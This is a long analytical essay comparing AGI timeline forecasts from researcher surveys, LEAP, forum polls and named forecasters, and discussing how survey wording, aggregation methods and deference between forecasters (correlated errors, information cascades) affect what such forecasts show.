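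Grace and colleagues accept that framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of their forecasts, but they still think the answers are worth having because AI researchers know the technology and how it has progressed. This is reasonable if people use the survey only for rough conclusions. It can support the claim that researchers disagree widely and think HLMI could come within a couple of decades, but not a claim that depends on whether the date is 2042 or 2047.

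AI Impacts discovered the framing effects by testing different wordings on large random groups. Nobody can run that test on a single blogger, so the results don't show that other forecasters are more consistent. Someone who has spent years on AI timelines probably has a more settled view than a respondent with 15 minutes, so the wording would affect her less, but she could still be wrong.

### Mean, median and a combined date

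Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers with two larger changes. He combined the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, and took the median of respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean.

| | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, usual method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, usual method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His figure of 2110 for FAOL is six years earlier than the published one.

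The mean and the median differ because the answers are lopsided. Suppose eight out of ten respondents give FAOL a 2% chance by 2040 and the other two give it 80%. The mean is 17.6% and the median is 2%. If seven respondents say 99% for a much later year and three say 20%, the mean is 75.3% and the median is 99%. The median curve therefore starts below the mean curve and ends above it, so it is steeper and makes the forecast look more certain. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four occupations he examined.

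Many respondents put the probability of FAOL by 2080 or 2100 close to 0%, and many others put it close to 100%, so a mean near 50% would describe almost nobody's opinion. But in a group this divided, the median can change sharply when only a few people change their answers. If 51 people out of 100 say 5% and 49 say 95%, the median is 5%. If two people switch from 5% to 95%, the median jumps to 95%, while the mean rises only from 49.1% to 50.9%.

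The mean seems better than the median for someone deciding how much to trust the respondents. If she thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be the one worth listening to, she should give FAOL by 2040 a 17.6% chance. Using the median, she would ignore the two people who expect it soon. The median is more useful if she wants to describe a typical respondent or suspects that the extreme answers are careless.

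Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one forecast is 10% and the other drops from 1% to 0.1%, this method's result falls from 3.2% to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%. He couldn't apply it to the survey because many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, and one such answer can force the whole group's result to 0% or 100%.

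He has very low confidence that using the median is an improvement, and says he chose it only because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. He has moderate confidence in combining HLMI with FAOL, and high confidence in the flexible curves, which hardly change the result.

Nearly all of the 26-year move from 2047 to 2073 comes from adding the FAOL answers, rather than from using the median. Adamczewski says that when he keeps the two questions separate, his method gives 50% dates very similar to those from the usual method. Whether 2073 is a better date than 2047 therefore depends on whether one should combine the questions.

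He argues that AI Impacts should combine them because readers will remember only one date and, if given two, will pick the one they like. He also points out that AI Impacts already combines the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who objects to combining different framings should object to that too. The consistency point is fair, but if HLMI and FAOL are different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either, and if they are the same event, there is no particular reason to weight the two wordings equally. A reader with time to look at the separate medians will learn more from them than from any combined date.

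The usual HLMI curve and Adamczewski's curve nearly match in the early 2100s but differ most over the next few decades, the period that matters to the student and the trustee. One curve reaches a 20% chance by 2031, while the other doesn't reach it until 2048.

Adamczewski is very confident in his recommendation to show how much respondents disagree. In his combined data, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103. He also advises against quoting only the 50% date and suggests giving the 20% and 80% dates instead. AI Impacts could easily adopt both ideas without settling the argument about means and medians.

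### A share of votes reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute had a different problem with the wording of a question in LEAP's first survey. The question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and could plan and book a family holiday as well as a good travel agent. In the rapid one, it could write Pulitzer-worthy novels and develop new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%.

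In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. The answer is a predicted share of votes, not the chance that the scenario will happen. Bouchard compares it to an election forecast in which Joe Biden gets 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

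If a panelist thinks rapid progress has probability p, that a share a of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that a share b will choose it anyway if it doesn't, then the share she should expect is

pa + (1 − p)b.

Two invented panelists show why nobody can work backwards from the answer to the probability:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
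|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | 10% | 90% | 16% | 23% |
| Frank | 30% | 60% | 7% | 23% |

Frank thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Eve does, but both expect 23% of the panel to choose it.

Eve could also reasonably answer 16%, because she thinks the most likely result is that 16% of the panel will choose "rapid". That would be her best answer if the institute scored panelists by the size of their error, and 23% would be if it scored them by the square of the error. She might also misread the question. One of the panel's forecasters wrote under Bouchard's post that he had taken it to mean the chance that a scenario would get the most votes, which for Eve would be 10%.

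One of the report's authors defended the question in the same discussion. Asking about the panel's future verdict lets the institute score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. If it asked only how likely rapid progress was, people in 2030 might disagree about whether it had happened, and the institute couldn't score the forecasts. This is a good reason to ask about the verdict, but the institute could also have asked for the panelists' own probabilities, which most readers want to know, even if it couldn't score them.

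Bouchard also objects that the slow scenario already includes a lot of progress. She thinks it describes something close to AGI, and worries that offering it as the slowest option raised respondents' expectations. The author replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. A grant-maker who had recommended funding for the institute added that respondents gave the slow scenario only 28%, so they didn't seem to find it too ambitious.

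Bouchard answers that if respondents had given the slow scenario 95%, people could still have dismissed the problem by saying that respondents had seen through the wording. She is right that the answers to one version of a question can't show whether its wording biased them. Nobody could have guessed from the HLMI answers alone that asking about occupations would add 69 years. For the same reason, she can't show that there was a bias, only that the institute hadn't ruled it out.

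She also cites an earlier study by the institute that asked people to estimate the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. The LEAP author considers this a problem with measuring very small probabilities. That seems right, so the study is a poor guide to how much wording would affect a number like 23%.

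By early December 2025, the institute had accepted the criticism about probabilities. It changed the report and its forum announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Quoting this figure as a 23% chance of rapid progress repeats the original mistake.

The AGI forecasts from LEAP's 2026 survey also depend on the panel's verdict, but they don't have this problem because the institute asked for an actual probability.

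## Whether surveyed researchers agree with the forums

People on the forums who give a date for AGI usually name a year in the early or middle 2030s. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, so the forum dates are about ten years earlier than the first and more than sixty years earlier than the second. Much of the ten-year gap disappears when answers to similar questions are compared. The sixty-year gap shrinks but stays very large, and the forum dates also differ from those of LEAP's experts by well over a decade.

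### What forum users expect

Nobody has polled a random sample of forum users, so all the figures come from people who chose to answer. In a 2023 survey of LessWrong users, the median respondent expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do. The median answer for the singularity was 2040, though some people define the singularity as explosive economic growth and others as a point beyond which nobody can predict anything.

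A member of the Effective Altruism Forum later asked its users the same two questions, apparently in late 2025. The median for AGI was 2035, and about 15% of voters expected it by 2030. Voters had to pick from 21 fixed years, and the organiser estimated that the median would have been about 2034 if they could have chosen any year. The organiser also suspected that people who work on AI were more likely to vote and expected AGI sooner than other members, in which case the median for the whole forum would be later.

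The most informative poll covers people who lead work on catastrophic risks. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for such people, gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI. The organisers published the answers of the 59 who agreed to it:

- The median was 2033 and the mean 2034.
- The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and all of them from 2027 to 2045.
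- 22% of respondents gave AGI at least even odds by 2030, and 73% did by 2035.
- Among the 48 who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

The organisers defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and counted a job as automatable when somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. The FAOL question has nearly the same wording but requires every occupation. The organisers' definition includes physical work, which several attendees said had made their dates later. One put the difference at one to three years.

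One reader of the results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, which he thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another reader listed five camps he thought it left out, including academic machine learning and the campaigners for a pause. An attendee replied that about half of those camps were decently represented. The poll therefore measures the views of one influential part of the AI safety world better than those of the whole.

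Still, three groups of volunteers gave medians within five years of each other, so the forums seem to have a rough consensus on the first half of the 2030s. But one voter in the Effective Altruism Forum poll put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than one in 10,000.

### The forecasters they read

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's new forecasts for when an automated coder will exist. They define this as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

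They had several reasons for changing their forecasts. AI time horizons seemed to be doubling every four months or so, rather than every 5.5 months as they had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one.

An automated coder is much less capable than AGI. The two forecasters define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and their median dates for it also moved about 18 months earlier. A reader took one of the charts to show roughly even odds of AGI by July 2029, and nobody corrected this.

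In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had become slightly shorter and described a new way of making them. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If u is the uplift today, U the uplift at which an automated coder exists, and T the time in which u − 1 doubles, then the wait is

T × log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The formula gives a wait of 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, until spring 2028. If the uplift today were only 1.04, roughly the lowest value he considers possible, the wait would be about 44 months, until spring 2030. Even a very large error about how useful AI is today would therefore move the date by only two years. The assumption that the doubling will continue matters far more, and a sceptic would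 challenge it first.

The project also extrapolated from time horizons and from company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck by this agreement and became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the project admits that they may have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing beliefs.

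Lifland moves his own forecast later than the model's to allow for unnoticed mistakes. Brendan Halstead, their co-author, gives lower probabilities than the model for an automated coder, meaning AI that replaces the companies' programmers. He puts the chance at 60% by January 2030, compared with the model's 70%, and at 80% by January 2035, compared with nearly 90%.

Scott Alexander's median estimate for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, close to the median of the summit's attendees. On Astral Codex Ten, he explains that he gives a 25% chance to a date after 2045 partly because he worries that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything" and partly because he respects clever people who expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology.

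Ege Erdil is the best-known dissenter among the forecasters whom forum users read closely. In *AI Timelines*, a written discussion from November 2023, he, Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra each estimated when AI could automate 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40, although each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil later described each timeline as roughly three times as long as the next shortest.

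In April 2025, Erdil and his Mechanize co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they still expected AGI to take another three decades. That would be around 2055, eight years earlier than the 2063 date Erdil gave in his discussion with Kokotajlo and Cotra, though the two dates may not refer to exactly the same event.

Most other forecasters have changed their dates more than once since then. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks named people who have published at least two forecasts using similar definitions. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, several moved theirs later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Dario Amodei, and only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again.

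Revisions since then have mostly gone in the same direction. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, brought his forecast forward by about a year and thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%.

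In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, gave one of the most alarming forecasts. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), he sees a one in three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development. That is compatible with a median several years away, so his forecast isn't as far from the others as it may seem.

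Metaculus draws on a wider crowd than the forums. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that in February 2026, Metaculus users' median forecast was February 2028 for "weakly general AI", which only has to pass a fairly easy set of tests, and July 2033 for the main AGI question, which also requires robotics. By late July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. The forecast for the easier milestone had moved six months later and the forecast for the harder one nine months earlier, so whether the crowd seemed to have become more or less sceptical depended on the question.

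### The dates side by side

| Who | When asked | What they are dating | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong users | 2023 | AI can do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do | 2030 |
| Effective Altruism Forum users | Late 2025 | The same | 2035 |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Machines could do over 90% of 2025's jobs better and more cheaply | 2033 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
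| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Alexander | About 2026 | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Cotra | November 2023 | AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs | 2036 |
| Erdil | November 2023 | The same | 2063 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | April 2025 | AGI | About 2055 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | AI passes a set of tests that includes robotics | October 2032 |
| Published researchers | December 2024 | HLMI: machines could do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
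| Published researchers | December 2024 | FAOL: the same for every occupation | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI on sale beats strong professionals in non-physical jobs, and most of the panel agrees | 2050, if before 2100 |

### How much of the gap remains

The summit's attendees are the best group to compare with the published researchers, because both groups considered what machines could do, including physical work, and both used the standard "better and more cheaply". The median attendee said 2033, nine years before the researchers' date for HLMI.

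Part of this gap comes from how AI Impacts produces its date. The summit's organisers asked everyone for a year and took the median answer. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for a year and half for probabilities, which leads to later dates, and then averages everyone's probability curves. In 2023, the median researcher who gave a year put HLMI 20 years away, in 2043, four years before the published date of 2047. If the difference was the same in 2024, the comparable AI Impacts date is about 2038, five years after the attendees' 2033.

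The researchers also answered 14 months before the attendees did. Their date had moved five years earlier over the previous 14 months, and another shift of that size would close the gap. But several of the forecasters FutureSearch follows moved their dates later during 2025, so there is no strong reason to think the researchers moved theirs earlier. A gap of zero to five years seems reasonable.

HLMI also requires machines to do every task, while the attendees' AGI can leave up to a tenth of jobs to people. HLMI should therefore come later even if both groups have the same view of AI progress. But the researchers gave their HLMI date on the assumption that nothing seriously disrupts science, and without this assumption it would be somewhat later. These corrections work in opposite directions and neither is easy to measure, but nothing here suggests a large disagreement.

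FAOL gives a very different result, and there is a good case for using it as the comparison because the summit's organisers also asked about jobs. In 2023, the median researcher who gave a year put FAOL in 2093, 23 years before the published date of 2116. Subtracting the same 23 years from the 2024 date of 2098 gives 2075, which is still 42 years later than the attendees' median.

The last tenth of jobs might explain some of those 42 years, because FAOL requires automating even the hardest occupation. Nobody has asked researchers when machines will be able to do 90% of jobs, though the answer would be very useful. But the researchers' HLMI date is much closer to the attendees' 2033 than to their own FAOL date, with or without the adjustment for how AI Impacts asks its questions and averages the answers. Anyone who claims that "AI researchers" agree or disagree with the forums has chosen either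 the HLMI date or the FAOL date, perhaps without noticing.

In 2023, LessWrong users forecast 2030 in the site's survey, while the median researcher who gave a year forecast 2043 for HLMI. The LessWrong question set a lower bar, since it covered only intellectual work and did not require AI to be better or cheaper than people, but this is unlikely to explain the whole 13-year gap. The two groups have therefore probably moved closer since 2023, mainly because researchers' forecasts changed. The evidence is weak, though, because LessWrong users and summit attendees are different people.

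The forums' disagreement with LEAP's experts is harder to explain away. The experts answered in spring 2026, so their forecast is not out of date. Their question also excluded physical work, which should make the date earlier. Their median is about 2057, allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, which is 23 years after Alexander's 2034 for a rather similar event.

LEAP's definition is stricter than Alexander's in some ways, because it requires a product on sale that beats strong professionals. Alexander thinks AI will probably need less than four years to get from his AGI to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, which is more than LEAP requires. Adding those four years to his date, plus a generous two for the product launch and the panel's verdict, gives about 2040. Medians don't add up exactly, but the remaining difference of around 17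 years reflects a real disagreement about the future.

This gap is slightly larger because the forecasts rest on different assumptions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has been forecasting what will happen if AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Christiano's one-in-three estimate has a similar condition. A reader who expects some slowdown would need to move both forecasts later before planning around them, but LEAP's experts already had to allow for slowdowns.

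The deepest difference between the groups may be how far apart they place different milestones. On the forums, changing the definition usually moves the date by a few years. The shift is one to three years for physical work, according to one summit attendee, and less than four from Alexander's AGI to AI that outdoes geniuses. Among published researchers, changing "every task" to "every occupation" moves the date by more than half a century. Some of that gap surely comes from confusion about the wording. But many forum forecasters believe that AI will speed up AI research, so that soon after it reaches one milestone it will reach the others. Someone who doubts this has good reason to spread the milestones over decades.

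### Possible, likely soon, and reachable with current methods

People often conflate three claims about AGI: that it is possible this century, that it is likely within ten years, and that today's methods are enough to build it. Surveyed researchers and forum users agree with each other much more about the first claim than about the other two.

Nearly everyone accepts that AGI could arrive this century. LEAP's median expert gives it an 80% chance, and the researchers' forecast for full automation of labour (FAOL) reaches 50% just before 2100. Erdil, the dissenter, expects AGI by about the middle of the century. Even the forum voter who put the chance of AGI by 2035 below one in 10,000 thinks people will eventually build it if science keeps advancing as it has. The surveyed researchers' forecasts therefore give no support to dismissing AGI as science fiction.

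The groups disagree about whether AGI is more likely than not within ten years. Alexander puts the chance at a little over 50% by the end of 2036, and at least 73% of the summit's attendees would say 50% or more. The researchers' 2023 forecast for HLMI reached 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, so a straight line between those points gives about 29% by 2036. If the whole curve moved five years earlier in 2024, as the median did, the figure would be about 39%. LEAP's experts give about 20% by the end of 2039, and the researchers' 2023 forecast for FAOL doesn't reach 20% until 2051.

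The forums and the researchers are closer on the chance of an early arrival. The median attendee who answered the question gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, while the researchers gave a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031. For someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI within about five years, the two forecasts are practically the same. The LEAP and FAOL forecasts are much lower, so this agreement too depends on using the HLMI answers.

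The forums' views on current methods are less clear, because none of their polls asked about them. Most of the AAAI's respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and about half of Cybernews's thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Forum members often cite such results against each other. In the forum post *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a member who shares the respondents' doubts about scaling complains that people who confidently predict AGI soon sometimes don't know that most experts disagree with them.

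Wiblin treats the question as open. Current models may lack abilities that are hard to train with today's methods, such as learning from few examples, handling situations very unlike their training, or having original insights. He also points out that companies train AI heavily on coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much this improves AI at messier work such as running a small business. If the improvement carries over well, more of the same training might be enough; otherwise, AI could become excellent at programming but remain mediocre at management.

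Recent experience counts somewhat against the doubters. In late 2025, many people in the industry thought that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, would need some major new idea before they were useful. Agents became useful within months. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved any of the supposed obstacles, and companies had simply used more data, computing power and training of the same kind. This one group's mistake is a reason to be less confident about the next predicted obstacle, but it doesn't prove that there isn't one.

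The forum voter who thinks AGI by 2035 is almost impossible argues that nobody has the right theory of intelligence. The prominent researchers Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Jeff Hawkins each have a plan for reaching AGI, and the four plans rest on completely different ideas. The voter adds that nobody can predict discoveries, because predicting what a discovery will be would amount to making it. This is a good argument against confident dates, but if nobody can tell when the missing ideas will come, nobody can be 99.99% sure that they won't come in the next nine years.

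A person can also think that current methods are not enough and still expect AGI soon. Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* reports that Kokotajlo expects companies to automate coding and AI research first, and AI that improves itself to reach superintelligence quickly afterwards. On this view, today's methods only have to produce an AI that can do research well enough to find better methods. Kokotajlo could therefore be right about the date even if most of the AAAI's respondents are right about scaling.

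The weak point in this plan is uncertainty about how much automated researchers would achieve. They would still need computing power for experiments, and Wiblin thinks replacing a company's whole staff with AI might only double the speed of research, or might multiply it by ten or twenty. He thinks this uncertainty is one of the main reasons some people in the industry expect superintelligence in 2028 and others expect it in 15 to 25 years.

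### Disagreement within the groups

The published researchers disagree among themselves far more than the summit's attendees do. When Adamczewski combined the HLMI and FAOL answers from 2023, the middle half of the researchers' 50% dates ran from about 2045 to after 2120. The middle half of the attendees' dates covered five years. Combining the two questions makes the researchers look more divided than either question alone would, but the difference is still very large.

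Forecasters with similar medians can still be unsure of the date. Kokotajlo and Lifland are both famous for expecting AI soon, but in January 2026 Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of not arriving by 2195. Lifland's corresponding years were 2028 and 2165.

The groups' dates also overlap a good deal. In 2023, the median researcher who gave a year for HLMI said 2043, which is earlier than the latest answer from the summit, 2045. At least a quarter of researchers must have given even earlier dates, so many of their answers would have been unremarkable at the summit. Erdil debates with the forums' favourite forecasters but gives dates later than the researchers' median for HLMI. His dates and Kokotajlo's are more than 20 years apart, a far bigger gap than that between the summit's attendees and the researchers who answered about HLMI.

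A newcomer therefore can't infer someone's AI timeline from the group they belong to, but she can expect a summit attendee to give a date close to 2033. The five-year range is surprisingly narrow, given that people with hundreds of hours of study have differed by a factor of ten on the question. The attendees may agree because they know the same evidence and interpret it well, or because they have spent years listening to each other.

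## Beliefs that rest on other people's beliefs

The summit attendees' agreement on the early 2030s is impressive if each of them worked out a date alone. But if most of them took that date from the same few forecasters, an outsider learns little more from the poll than from reading those forecasters.

A commenter on Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) recalled that in 2018, more than a dozen people said AI was about to reach a certain milestone. They believed it because smart people they trusted had said so. The commenter tried to find the source of the belief and got as far as Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, so the commenter may have heard one person's forecast a dozen times. AI did reach the milestone about a year later. The dozen people had chosen a good source, but their agreement was no more evidence for the forecast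 than if only one of them had repeated it.

### What a copied opinion adds

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines someone cheating in a logic exam by looking at the answers of three equally good students. Anna has written one answer, while Beth and Chad have both written another. It seems sensible to go with Beth and Chad, unless the cheat saw Chad copy from Beth, in which case it is only Beth's judgment against Anna's.

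Goldman uses probabilities to show why. Let H be a claim, X the fact that a source believes it, and Y the fact that a follower believes it too. The strength of evidence for H is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. For the two opinions together, the ratio is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

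The last bracket is what the follower adds. A blind follower agrees with the source whether the source is right or wrong, so the bracket is 1/1 and multiplying by it changes nothing. The bracket is also 1 for a follower who agrees 40% of the time whether the source is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Suppose the student from the earlier sections gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040. A forecaster then predicts that it will, and she thinks he is three times as likely to say this if it is true, which raises her probability to 43%. What she should believe after a second person agrees depends on how that person reached the same view:

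| The second person | Likelihood ratio | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the forecaster | 1 | 43% |
| Agrees 90% of the time when he is right and 60% when he is wrong | 1.5 | 53% |
| Is equally good and worked separately | 3 | 69% |

A hundred people who always repeat the forecaster would leave her at 43%.

The person in the middle row shows that talking to a source doesn't make an opinion worthless. Goldman describes someone who listens to a source's reasons, thinks of objections the source missed, and agrees only after finding that those objections fail. Eli Lifland can learn a lot from Daniel Kokotajlo and still add evidence, as long as he would have noticed at least some of Kokotajlo's mistakes.

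Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts' opinions are independent until she learns otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. His caution applies to AI timelines, since many of the best-known forecasters have worked together or read each other for years.

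### Followers who choose their source well

In *When experts disagree* (2006), Coady objects that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, using one of Coady's examples. Several sensible people believe a weather forecast only because a particular meteorologist made it. They may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging meteorologists, because they have noticed how often this one is right. Their trust is then a reason to believe the forecast.

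Coady is right about such followers, but the evidence they add has a limit. Suppose a forecaster answers a yes-or-no question to which both answers seemed equally likely. The student thinks he is equally likely to be good, meaning right 80% of the time, or only guessing. She should therefore put the chance that his answer is right at 65%. She then learns that he has a follower who follows 90% of good forecasters and only 30% of guessers. This raises the chance that he is good to 75%, and the chance that his answer is right to 72.5%.

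More followers who chose him independently would bring her confidence closer to 80%, but no number of them could raise it above that. Their choices can show only that he is a good forecaster, and good forecasters are wrong 20% of the time. If the followers chose him because he was already popular, their choices don't show that he is a good forecaster.

This doesn't refute Goldman's calculation, but Coady has shown that fewer followers are non-discriminating reflectors than Goldman's example of a guru and his disciples might suggest. A follower who tends to choose good sources isn't one, because he is more likely to agree with a source who is right than with one who is wrong.

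Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013. Alves and Posselt adapt one of her cases to a man with coeliac disease who falls ill after eating a pizza. Two food analysts examine the pizza. Catarina says it contained gluten, and Daniel says it did not. A third analyst, Abigail, wasn't there but believes Catarina. Lackey thinks Abigail's opinion counts for something if she used her own judgement, for example by considering Catarina's reliability and whether the result fitted what she knew about food. If Abigail would have repeated anything Catarina said, her opinion counts for nothing, but Lackey would then no longer regard her as Catarina's equal as an expert.

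Barnett accepts much of this but thinks it matters whether one could have predicted the agreement. If the patient didn't know what Abigail would think of Catarina, Abigail's agreement gives him new evidence, but if he already knew that she trusted Catarina, he could have predicted it and it adds nothing. Her trust is still a reason to think Catarina is reliable, but he should count it only once, however many of Catarina's results Abigail accepts.

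Barnett also shows that opinions can be dependent even when nobody has copied anyone else. In Barnett's example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people do it by the way chickens strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and everyone applies them perfectly. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the chicken is about equally likely to be either, because the millions all used the same method.

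Many AI timelines rely on the trend in how long a task AI systems can complete. Two people who extend this trend at the same speed will get similar dates even if they have never heard of each other, and if the trend breaks, they will both be wrong. The student therefore needs to find out which forecasters use the same method, as well as which ones talk to each other.

Coady extends his argument to rumours, claiming that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people tend not to pass on what they find implausible. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, objects that if a group shares a false belief, its members will find rumours that fit the belief plausible and will spread them. He grants that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and become more so over time, but people there have a stake in the truth, know which colleagues are reliable, and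 can often ask somebody who has the facts. Forum members arguably meet the first two conditions, but they can't meet the third, because nobody has the facts about when AGI will arrive.

### How many opinions a crowd is worth

A simple formula gives the number of independent opinions that a crowd is worth. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, each forecast has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r. If r is 0, their mistakes are unrelated, and if r is 1, they all make the same mistake. The error of their average has variance

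σ² [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

The average of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, m is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more people hardly helps:

| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
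| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, a crowd of them is never worth more than 1/r independent opinions, however large it grows. If the errors of the 59 summit attendees had a correlation of 0.5, the attendees would be worth about two independent opinions. Five equally good forecasters whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 would be worth about three and a half. Large surveys of researchers have the same problem, since a thousand people trained in one field may well share a mistake.

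Correlated errors also make a group look more certain than it should be. Suppose each forecaster is typically wrong by ten years and r is 0.9. Their dates will typically lie about three years from the group's average, but that average will typically be about nine and a half years from the truth. Someone who sees the narrow spread could easily conclude that the group knows the answer to within a few years.

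Nobody can measure r for AGI dates until AGI arrives and the errors are known. On shorter-range questions about AI, r seems to be high. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both the superforecasters and the domain experts underestimated progress on all four AI tests with known results. The formula also treats every pair of forecasters as equally related, although real groups contain both close colleagues and near strangers. The formula is still a useful check on the feeling that twenty people can't all be wrong.

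### How a cascade starts

Copying can spoil a crowd's judgement even when everyone in it is sensible. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models this with people who choose one after another. Each person has some private evidence and can see the earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them.

Their model describes adopting or rejecting a behaviour, but it applies equally well to a question such as whether AGI will arrive by 2040. Suppose yes and no seem equally likely at first, and each person's private evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time.

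1. The first person gives the answer her evidence points to, so everyone can tell what her evidence was.
2. The second person does the same if his evidence agrees with her answer. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If the first two both said yes, the third person says yes whatever her own evidence is. Even if it points to no, the chance that yes is right is still about 57%.
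4. The fourth person knows that the third would have said yes in any case, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was and also says yes, as does everyone after him.

When people answer a question in turn and can see the earlier answers, an information cascade starts if the first two agree: everyone after them gives the same answer, whatever their own evidence suggests. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

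Suppose the right answer is yes. The chance that the first two people both say yes is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 59.5%,

and the chance that they both say no is

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 19.5%.

In the remaining 21% of cases they disagree, and the next two people face the same odds. A cascade almost always starts eventually, and 24.7% of cascades settle on the wrong answer (0.195/(1 − 0.21)).

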